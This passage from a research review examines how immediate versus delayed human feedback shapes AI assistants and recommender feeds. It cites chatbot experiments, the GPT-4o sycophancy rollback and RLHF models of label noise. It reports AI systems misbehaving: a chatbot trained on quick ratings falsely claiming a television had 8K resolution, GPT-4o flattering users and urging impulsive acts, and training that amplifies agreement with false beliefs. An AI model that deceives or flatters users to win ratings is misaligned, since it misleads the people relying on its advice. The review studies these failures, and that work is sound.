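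The simulations mostly supported this. Simulated customers gave one model trained on immediate feedback a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their decisions scored −0.71 on average. Training on hindsight feedback instead raised the decision score to 0.18, or to 0.12 with a smaller, less accurate simulator. In the television example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended C.

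Liang and colleagues next randomly assigned 200 people to the two kinds of chatbot. Participants asked about the feature they needed or the price, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Only buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, but everyone gave a second rating, this time of their long-term satisfaction. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product.

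| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good, and collecting more of those ratings wouldn't have helped. Among customers who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, first ratings were not significantly correlated with the quality of the decision, though they were among customers who used the other chatbot.

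The second question was asked later than the first and was also worded differently, asking about the long term. The change in wording can't account for the drop, because the other group's average barely changed when its question was reworded in the same way.

The experiment shows how new information changes ratings, but it doesn't test for present bias. Most people finished the study in about five minutes, and the television was imaginary, so they had nothing to enjoy straight away. Someone who cared only about the final outcome would also have been happy at first, because the chatbot had told them that the television met their requirement. Testing for present bias would require telling people the truth before the first rating and offering them a real temptation.

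The simulated judge is another reason for caution. Liang and colleagues compared its preferences with those of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and it agreed with the majority every time. That is encouraging, but a judge that agreed with the majority only three times in four would still have about a 6% chance of agreeing in all ten. Nobody has shown that a chatbot trained on real shoppers' immediate ratings would mislead people as badly as this one did.

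### Asking again two days later

People find out how advice turned out at unpredictable times, if at all. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tried to detect these moments with a browser extension. When a user talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about one of nine topics, such as shopping, travel or homework, the extension asked for ratings on a five-point scale. If the user later opened an email on the same topic that shared enough words with the conversation, the extension showed the old exchange and asked whether they would now rate it differently.

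Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart.

| Quality rated | Ratings that changed | Went up | Went down | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | above .1 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | .045 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | .068 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | above .1 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 | .083 |

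On every quality, most changes were for the worse, but only the change in trust was statistically significant. If the five tests were independent and there were no real changes, at least one test would still produce a p-value below .05 about 23% of the time. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which makes it .01 here, and the change in trust is not significant at that level.

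The p-values also look odd given the counts. If the 29 changes in clarity were independent, the odds against all of them going down by chance would be hundreds of millions to one, yet the p-value is .068. A common version of the test gives exactly .068 when four people all shift in the same direction, so the researchers probably compared each person's averages instead of treating every rating as separate evidence. That is sensible because one person's ratings tend to be similar, but it means that very few people account for the result.

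Part of the fall could come from the scale's upper limit, as with the harm ratings. The follow-up question also invited people to reconsider, and no comparison group re-rated the same kind of conversation without a relevant event in between.

The interviews help explain why people changed their minds. One participant confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy because ChatGPT had described it, then lowered their rating when a colleague pointed out that the policy no longer applied. Another discussed a school project, then read several research papers and raised their ratings for relevance and accuracy because of what they had learned. More than two-thirds of the recorded conversations were about homework, so few participants would have had much reason to trade long-term benefit for a pleasant reply.

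One participant said that answering the surveys repeatedly made her more aware of how readily the AI agreed with her and praised her. She concluded that she "shouldn't take every feedback too high," although no outcome had proved the AI wrong. This is a rare hint that frequent questions about AI can make people harder to flatter rather than easier to sway. But it comes from one person, who was also keeping a daily diary for the study, and another participant reported "nothing too thought provoking."

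### When the person has changed

Much larger trials have examined how people change as they use an AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions, which ranged from cold and formal to warm, as if seeking friendship. They made the versions by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity at different strengths. After each conversation, people rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the AI was.

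In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions fell by about 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by about 0.19. Ratings of helpfulness differed very little between warm and cold versions throughout the month. A developer who compared the versions after one conversation would have judged their relative helpfulness correctly but overestimated how much people would continue to enjoy the warmth.

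At the end of each week, people also rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Kirk and colleagues used this rating to measure how much people wanted the AI, as opposed to how much they liked it. The rating rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, with most of the rise in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The researchers fitted a trend to each person's answers and found that 23.0% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less.

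The 23.0% figure covers everyone in the trial, including people with the coldest versions, and counts anyone whose wanting trended upward and liking trended downward, however slightly. Kirk and colleagues estimate that using a warm version instead of a cold one produces this pattern in one additional person out of every 23, or about 4 in 100. Most of the 23.0% would therefore probably have shown it with a cold AI too. Discussing emotions with a warm AI, rather than debating politics with a cold one, had a larger effect, producing one additional case for every 11 people.

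Repeated use can also change whom people want to talk to. In the longest study from *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after, the researchers asked them whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues, and whether they would choose a human. People could say yes to both.

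| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

People who discussed non-personal topics barely changed, although they too had used ChatGPT every day for the same month. The shift therefore seems to depend on what people talked about. The groups started some way apart, but the difference in how much they moved towards AI remained after the researchers adjusted for this. A larger worry is that the analysis includes only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and they may have been unusually willing to keep talking to an AI.

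Neither trial shows that frequent questions change people's preferences, because neither randomly varied how often people answered them. Kirk and colleagues varied the AI's warmth, and Shi and colleagues varied the topic. Kirk and colleagues also ran a second study in which 1,506 people had one session with the AI and answered follow-up questions a month later. These people talked to the AI less and rated it less often than the daily users, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effect of talking to the AI from the effect of rating it. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to the two studies.

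It can also be hard to tell whether people's needs have changed or they have learned more about AI. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues had people talk about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The AI group also found AI more supportive than they had expected. Perhaps their needs had not changed and they had just learned that an AI could meet them.

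Exposure to sycophantic AI may also change how people feel about each other. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people through 12 sessions over three weeks and reports the effect described in its title.

People's standards can rise even if they have no attachment to any particular AI. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that stayed the same throughout. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, grew by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also grew among votes from the same visitor, although the site identifies visitors by network address, which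 several people can share.

People who arrived later were harsher from their first vote, so practice at voting can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues think that expectations rose as newer models improved. The trend appeared even for easy prompts in English, though visitors may also have begun to ask harder questions. In 2024, the stronger model's share of clear wins stayed flat, as expected if higher standards, like shared framing effects, cancel out in a comparison.

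This complicates any comparison between an immediate rating and one made months later. If Ana rates her assistant's reply again next year and gives it 25, she may think no less of the advice than she did after the first week. She may just have used better assistants since then.

### When a later rating is worse

Liang and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for waiting. Suppose that each step into the future counts γ times as much as the step before, and that the value of one step can vary by at most R. When a person has seen N steps of consequences, the part they haven't seen can change their comparison of two replies by at most

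γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and R at 1, this limit is 9 when N is zero, 3.1 after ten steps and 1.1 after twenty. The longer people wait before giving a rating, the less the consequences they haven't yet seen can matter. But the argument assumes that, apart from random error, people correctly judge the consequences they have seen. In practice, they may have forgotten the advice or misunderstood what caused the outcome.

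The simplest problem with later ratings is that people forget the original exchange. Gebreegziabher and colleagues showed it to participants beside the second question, and participants found that records of what they had looked up in the meantime also helped them remember. Asking people about "last week's advice" without showing it may mostly measure their general opinion of the assistant.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, once an outcome is known, how predictable it was. After her email goes badly, Ana may feel that any sensible assistant would have predicted it. She may be right, but people can judge reasonable advice just as harshly when it happens to fail. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether their participants' later ratings reflected better judgment, changed expectations or hindsight bias.

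Later ratings also depend on unrelated events. Ana's manager might have reacted badly because of an argument at home that morning. Suppose good advice works out 80% of the time and poor advice 40% of the time, and people rate only the result. If one person follows the good advice and another the poor advice, the good advice will get the better rating 48% of the time, the poor advice 8% of the time, and they will tie 44% of the time. One late rating is therefore weak evidence, but over many users the good advice will get better ratings on average. Averaging won't help if the same event affects everyone, such as a stock market crash just after thousands of people have asked an assistant whether to invest.

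People may also blame the wrong piece of advice. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 people play a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, and each decision affected what happened next. After losing, they often failed to identify the decisions that had caused the loss and blamed the wrong adviser. The sample was small, and players might do better with more than 30 seconds for each decision. Still, someone who rates a long conversation a week later has a similar problem, because a single poor suggestion can lead to a bad result even when the others were good.

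People see only the outcome of the option they chose, so even someone who judges that outcome perfectly can miss a better alternative. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with hindsight feedback mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it and got what they had asked for, so they had no reason to complain about the outcome. Under the researchers' scoring rule, the decision was worth 0.81 rather than 1. To notice the loss, the customer would have needed to know about the cheaper machine, and waiting longer would not have revealed it.

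Delaying the question also doesn't help when using the AI has changed the person who answers it. In the month-long trial, some people enjoyed the AI less over time but grew sadder about losing it. If a developer had asked them whether they wanted to keep it, more of them might have said yes in the fourth week than in the first. The later answer would have been based on more experience, but it could partly reflect an attachment that the AI had created.

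## What deployed assistants and feeds show

Evidence from deployed products covers far more people than any experiment, but it rarely separates the effect of question frequency from the effects of effort, timing or wording, because companies often change several things at once.

### How assistants ask for ratings in 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let people rate a reply with one of two buttons. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* describes buttons marked "Good response" and "Bad response", and says users can also choose a reason or write a comment. The buttons are always available, so users decide how often they answer. *Constraining Participation* (2024) contrasts such feedback with the earlier way people contributed to training, which was passive and involuntary, through the data developers used.

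Companies say they use these answers for more than training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* also mentions research and the study of user behaviour, and says that the company separates each rating from the user's identity before using it. Google's *What happens when you send feedback* says that, for one of the company's notebook products, trained reviewers look at the ratings and any content sent with them. Organisations that pay for Claude can switch off the rating buttons for all their members, according to Anthropic's page for commercial customers, so some workplaces may contribute no ratings.

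The company decides when to ask users to choose between side-by-side responses. *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the ChatGPT prompt as "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT," followed by "Which response do you prefer?" Another post, *Stupid Feature*, quotes a different wording, which adds "Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." Neither wording is neutral. Mentioning a new version might make people look for the reply that seems newer, and telling them that their choice will improve ChatGPT might encourage them to pick the reply that teaches it how to behave instead of the one they like.

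The first user deletes the chat whenever the question appears, so OpenAI never learns what that person prefers. The second complains about having to choose between nearly identical replies, or between two wrong ones. Developers who try out Google's models in AI Studio "might occasionally" see a similar comparison, according to Google's *Feedback*. Google records both replies and the choice, so it could at least check later whether the replies differed much.

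A third kind of prompt covers a whole working session. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes shows users the question "How is Claude doing this session?" Anthropic's *Data usage* says that the survey records only the rating and that the company can't use the answers for training. Anthropic asks separately whether it may look at the transcript.

Users can also set the probability that the survey appears, from 0 to 1, which changes its frequency without changing the wording or the effort of answering. If Anthropic assigned these rates at random, it could come close to the missing experiment on frequency by testing whether people answer differently when the question follows nearly every session rather than one in twenty.

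### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The release finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

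The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

Adding a new signal can change which reply wins even if the old signal stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 8. If the main signal has a weight of 70% and thumbs ratings 30%, the honest reply wins by 7.1 to 6.6. With equal weights, the flattering reply wins by 7 to 6.5.

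Before the launch, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users. It judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, and the results were favourable. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It launched the update anyway because users seemed to like it, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

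The user tests were a poor check on the new training signal because they relied partly on the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a test that counts them, whether or not it has become more helpful. Anthropic's session survey avoids this problem, at least in principle, because its answers aren't used for training.

OpenAI combined several changes in the update, so it doesn't prove that quick feedback makes an assistant sycophantic. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." In its fuller account, later the same week, it said that each of the changes may have played a part. To isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings, OpenAI would have to train two versions that differed only in whether they used them. Even that comparison wouldn't show which feature of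 the ratings was responsible, or how much depended on who gave them. A careful weekly survey might not have favoured flattery, but adding it to the reward could also have diluted the main signal.

OpenAI promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily when it collects and uses feedback. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good, and sometimes offer early versions to volunteers. Neither account defines long-term satisfaction or says how much weight it will get. OpenAI may still train on rated conversations, but this wouldn't necessarily break its promise, because it could give the ratings less weight than before.

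### Who is left to answer

A survey of current users misses the people who have stopped using the product. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Xiu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) calculates how much this could matter for a voice assistant. In its example, 60% of users are satisfied, and unsatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to return.

Suppose 1,000 people used the assistant last month and 600 of them were satisfied. This month 80% of the satisfied users return (480 people), but only 50% of the unsatisfied ones do (200 people). Another 200 people come back after a break, with the usual split of 120 satisfied and 80 unsatisfied. A survey of all this month's users would find 600 satisfied and 280 unsatisfied, so it would report 68% satisfaction, up from 60%. If the total number of users stays steady, any 30-point gap in return rates gives about the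 same result. Surveying active users every day wouldn't correct this bias, because the people who left would be missing every time.

The 30-point gap is an assumption, but Xiu and colleagues measured a much smaller one. They sampled about 14,000 smartphone users, had reviewers judge one exchange from each, and tracked who used the assistant again. The effect of an unhelpful answer peaked about a day later, when it lowered the chance of returning by 3.2 percentage points, and was no longer significant after about a week. A gap of 3.2 points would raise the apparent satisfaction rate only from 60% to 60.8%. But dissatisfaction with the whole assistant could drive away many more people than a single unhelpful answer does. The researchers also couldn't assign good and bad answers at random, though they adjusted for factors such as the type of request and users' earlier activity.

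People who keep using an assistant may also learn to make fewer unusual requests. In a second, six-month sample, Xiu and colleagues scored how unusual people's requests were. "Will it rain today" scored low, for example, and a question about barometric pressure scored high. New users' scores were 30% higher than existing users' in the first month, then gradually fell to about the same level. People who soon gave up averaged 10.6, compared with 7.5 for those who stayed. The assistant was nearly three times as likely to give an unhelpful answer to the unusual requests. Satisfaction could therefore rise even if the assistant stayed the same, because some people had left and others had stopped asking questions it couldn't handle.

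Among the people who do return, few answer. If 60% of returning users are satisfied, and satisfied users answer 2% of surveys while the rest answer 1%, the results will show 75% satisfaction. Thumbs ratings could be biased the other way if annoyed people press a button more often than contented ones. A company can correct some of this by giving extra weight to groups that seldom answer, as Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes for a survey in its short-video feed. This works well when the company can identify the groups, such as new users, but less well if people stay silent because they are unhappy, since the company doesn't know how unhappy they are.

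Imperfect corrections may still be worth making. After one platform launched a survey model designed to reduce bias, user reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%, according to *USM* (2024).

### What people click and what they say they want

Social media feeds learn from behaviour that takes even less thought than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Companies treat scrolling, clicking and watching as signs of what people want, without asking them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host whose guest has eaten a whole bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl when the guest was hoping someone would take it away, though the guest might have been glad of more if it had held salad.

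In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a forward-looking side. The forward-looking side gets an average value of v from each item while it remains interested, and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. But each item also has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive side, and then the user goes on to the next item even if the forward-looking side has had enough. For people who choose to visit,

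expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit that people want, and the second covers the time they spend unable to stop. If the expected benefit is negative, they stay away. With v at 2 and W at 1, the model gives these results:

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
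| Original feed | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds people's interest longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to stop watching | 4/5 | 4/5 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still | 4/5 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

A company that sees only the length of visits can't distinguish the second feed from the third, however many visits it records. If it keeps making the feed harder to stop watching, visits grow longer until the benefit reaches zero, and beyond that point people abruptly quit. This happens even though the company in the model wants to make users happy and doesn't care about profit.

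Kleinberg and colleagues accept that compelling content can be good for people. Some content becomes more enjoyable as it becomes harder to put down, and visits and benefits can then grow together for a while. They also assume that the forward-looking side's wishes are the person's actual preferences, so they can't use the model to show that someone who enjoys an evening of scrolling is mistaken.

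On Twitter, what people engaged with differed from what they said they wanted, but less than this theory might suggest. Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

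Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets the result reversed, and the algorithm's choices scored 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those tweets also expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a particularly poor guide to which political tweets people wanted.

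Both differences in stated preference are small. The study also compares two kinds of evidence rather than two frequencies of asking. People answered questions about roughly twenty tweets in one sitting, which may have tired them, although the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks.

Milli and colleagues also tested what would happen if Twitter followed people's stated preferences. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and picked the ten that person most wanted. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It showed readers less hostility towards their own side and about as much towards the other side. The more deliberate question removed some of what people disliked reading without making them more willing to hear from their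 opponents.

This one-sidedness may be avoidable. The researchers had few tweets to choose from, and about half came from the algorithm, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. When they broke ties between equally wanted tweets by avoiding hostile ones, they reduced hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. They also cite a Facebook study by Amanda Agan and colleagues in which ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. Whether people are more open-minded in what they say they want than in what they click on seems to depend on the subject.

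### One-tap surveys inside a video feed

Some platforms now ask users in the feed whether they are satisfied with what they see. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese company Kuaishou that shows a small panel while a video plays. The panel asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" and "Uncertain". Viewers answer with one tap, and the video keeps playing. The panel appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so people who swipe away at once usually don't see it.

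Kuaishou asks a question on only about 0.5% of views, and people answer fewer than 2% of the questions. A million views therefore produce about 5,000 questions and fewer than 100 answers. Li and colleagues trained a separate part of the ranking model on the answers so that clicks and watch time wouldn't outweigh them, then used that part to adjust the main rankings.

In a seven-day randomised test in one section of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.93%, dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and watch time rose by 0.56%. The gains are small, but they suggest that companies don't always have to choose between satisfaction and watch time. All three measures also improved in the second section.

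However, the test measured satisfaction with the same question that the researchers had used for training, much as OpenAI had tested its update partly with thumbs ratings. The question also covers only a single video and the experience of the moment. Someone could honestly tap "Satisfied" after each of forty videos and still wish they had gone to bed earlier, but nobody asked them about the evening as a whole. Satisfied answers went together with more positive behaviour, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of validity. This suggests that people weren't tapping at random, but it can't show that the answers provide the information missing from the behaviour.

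In randomly chosen sessions, Meta asks Facebook Reels users "To what extent does this video match your interests?" on a scale from 1 to 5. When Meta's earlier rules predicted that a video would match someone's interests, the user's answer confirmed it only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4% and engagement by 5.2%. The answers improved the predictions even though Meta had simplified the 1-to-5 ratings to two grades before training, partly to reduce noise. A low-effort question can therefore add useful information when the alternative is to guess from clicks.

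### Faults that quick signals catch

Light, frequent signals are especially good at revealing sudden changes. Suppose an assistant gives a million replies a day, and users press thumbs-down on 1% of them. If the presses are independent, chance typically moves this daily total of 10,000 by about 100. A faulty update that raises the rate to 1.1% adds 1,000 presses, which the company can notice within a day. In a weekly survey of 500 people, 10% of whom are normally unhappy, the same proportional rise would take the number of unhappy answers from about 50 to 55, and chance alone often moves that number by 7. Real presses are less independent, because one annoyed person may press the button repeatedly, but there are so many more of them that they would probably still give the earlier warning.

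Bias also matters less for this purpose. If only impatient people press thumbs-down, they do so before and after the update, so a jump in thumbs-downs still means something has changed. OpenAI similarly justifies using the ratings by saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

This alarm works only for faults that people dislike at the time. Flattery may bring more thumbs-up, and the GPT-4o update did well in user tests before its launch. But OpenAI recognised the problem after only a weekend of monitoring the full release, which included user feedback. OpenAI doesn't say how much of that feedback was thumbs ratings and how much was written complaints. People who enjoy one flattering reply may still object when they notice that every reply flatters them.

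In *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), Stray, Vendrov and colleagues argue that platforms should rely more on people's informed, considered judgments. They suggest showing people a summary of what they were recommended and how they used the platform over the past month, giving them time to reflect, and then asking how happy they are with it. A monthly review like this could reveal a slow drift towards flattery that thumbs-up ratings would reward. It would probably have been too slow to catch the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew within a week.

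## What this means for systems that learn from preferences

Quick ratings can help a company notice a faulty update, but training on them can also cause the fault. The harm depends partly on how many ratings are wrong, but more on whether the errors are in the same direction.

### How slips and one-sided errors reach the reward model

Suppose labellers press the wrong button in a share ε of comparisons, regardless of which reply is better. If a share P of them prefers reply A, the share that chooses it is

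(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P)

When reply A is one point ahead on the Bradley-Terry scale, 73% of people prefer it. If people slip and choose the reply they don't prefer in 10% of comparisons, 68% choose A, and the reward model fits a gap of 0.78 instead of 1. Larger gaps shrink more, so a lead of four points becomes about two. No fitted gap can exceed 2.2, because slips keep any reply from winning more than 90% of the time. The reward model still ranks the replies correctly, but it scores an excellent reply only moderately higher than a fair one.

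Suppose a question's wording shifts an even choice between a warm reply and a blunt one to 60–40 in favour of the warm one. The reward model then fits a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, where there should be none. If the wording adds 0.41 to every such comparison, a warm reply that is really 0.3 points worse will score higher than the blunt one.

Optimisation then magnifies the gap. In the ideal case, an extra gap of Δ multiplies the odds of a warm reply over a blunt one by exp(Δ/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use this formula to follow a much smaller bias, which turns an even choice into 53–47 and adds about 0.12 to the gap. If 10% of replies were warm before training, and warm and blunt replies were otherwise equally good, the formula gives these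 shares afterwards:

| Bias in the labels | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53–47 | 11.1% | 12.4% | 27.0% |
| 60–40 | 14.3% | 20.0% | 86.5% |

Real training stops short of this ideal, so the exact figures are only illustrative. Slips weaken the effect of training, much as a stronger penalty would. A developer can compensate by lowering the penalty, but that also strengthens the effect of every one-sided error.

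Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are mainly concerned with labellers under strain, who might come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort. The earlier measurement model assumed that passing states average out, but people who work for the same contractor and read the same distressing material may share a state. If a fifth of the labels come from people under strain, and strain shifts their choices by 15 percentage points, the overall result shifts by 3 points, however many labels are collected. Shared conditions also make the labels less informative. With 1,000 labellers in teams of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each team, the group provides about as much information as 48 independent people. These numbers are invented, and the evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators rather than from people who compare AI replies.

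### An experiment with deliberately swapped labels

Wu tested the effect of wrong labels using Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 training comparisons. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected replies in a random share of the pairs, then trained two reward models of different sizes. The average gap in score between preferred and rejected replies halved with 16.3% of labels swapped in the smaller model and 32.6% in the larger one.

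Swapping 10% of labels lowered accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons in which the model gives the preferred reply a higher score, by just 0.9 percentage points. A developer who checks only accuracy would therefore miss most of the damage.

Much of this is expected mathematically, because slips shrink gaps without changing the order. By the formula above, a very small gap halves when 25% of labels are wrong, and a gap of 3 halves at about 15%. But with 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model did change the order, reversing about 11% of the preferences of a model trained on the original labels. Accuracy hardly changed because some of these reversals corrected earlier mistakes.

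Random errors also produced a small bias. As Wu swapped more labels, the correlation between a reply's score and its length rose from 0.16 to 0.29 by the time 30% of the labels were wrong. Length was presumably an easy pattern to learn when the labels were less informative about quality. Random errors in hasty ratings may therefore become a systematic bias in a model trained on them.

Errors on close comparisons did the most damage. Swapping the 30% of labels with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. The kidney studies found that people are also least consistent on close pairs, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. But Wu swapped every label in the chosen group, whereas someone who can't decide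 will be right about half the time. The test is therefore closer to a layout that consistently pushes undecided people towards the worse reply than to ordinary indecision.

Wu then used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies, and judged the picks with a model trained on the original labels. With half the labels swapped, the labels carried no information, so the picks were no better than random. The damaged models' own scores still rose as the number of replies increased, because the highest of 64 numbers tends to be higher than the highest of two. A rising reward during training is therefore no evidence that the labels were sound.

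### How training amplifies agreement

Sycophancy shows how a one-sided error can grow. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact condition for it, considering only prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Let A be 1 if a reply endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let r be the reply's reward. For a given prompt, ideal training makes agreement more common exactly when

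Cov(A, exp(r/λ)) > 0

where the covariance covers the replies the model would have given before training. The condition holds when the average of exp(r/λ) is higher among agreeing replies than among correcting ones. With a strong penalty, this is nearly the same as comparing average rewards. With a weak one, a few replies with very high rewards can decide the result.

Suppose a user makes a mistake, and half of a model's replies agree with the user while the other half correct the mistake. Every correcting reply gets a reward of 1. Of the agreeing replies, 90% get 0, and the other 10%, which are especially charming, get 3.

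| Penalty λ | Average of exp(r/λ), agreeing | Average of exp(r/λ), correcting | Agreeing replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.65 | 45% |
| 1 | 2.91 | 2.72 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 41.2 | 7.4 | 85% |

Agreeing replies have the lower average reward throughout, at 0.3. Light training makes the model slightly more truthful, but stronger training makes it flatter people most of the time. A developer who tested only a lightly trained version would draw the wrong conclusion.

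Shapira and colleagues also trace the rewards back to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one can favour agreement as such. If the Bradley-Terry model fits people's choices, agreeing replies earn a higher average reward exactly when their average log-odds of winning those comparisons are above zero. A few pairs in which people strongly prefer correction can therefore outweigh many in which they slightly prefer agreement. For example, if agreement wins 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 2% of the time in the tenth, the average is about −0.21 and correcting replies earn the higher reward.

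To test how often agreement scores higher than correction, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the best-scoring of several replies then increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Human feedback therefore favoured correction more often than agreement, at least on questions with a factual answer. Agreement might do better on questions without one, such as a request for advice on an angry email.

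Shapira and colleagues suspect that feedback is more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, because that person may share the reply's mistake. If so, Ana's thumbs-up is riskier training data than a stranger's comparison, even if she spends as much time on it. Testing this would require an experiment in which prompt writers and strangers rate the same replies in the same format.

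The researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing replies, just large enough to stop agreement from becoming more common. In the last row of the table, that penalty is 0.86. This remedy requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and strong training pressure may lead a model to produce flattery that the detector misses.

### When changing the person pays

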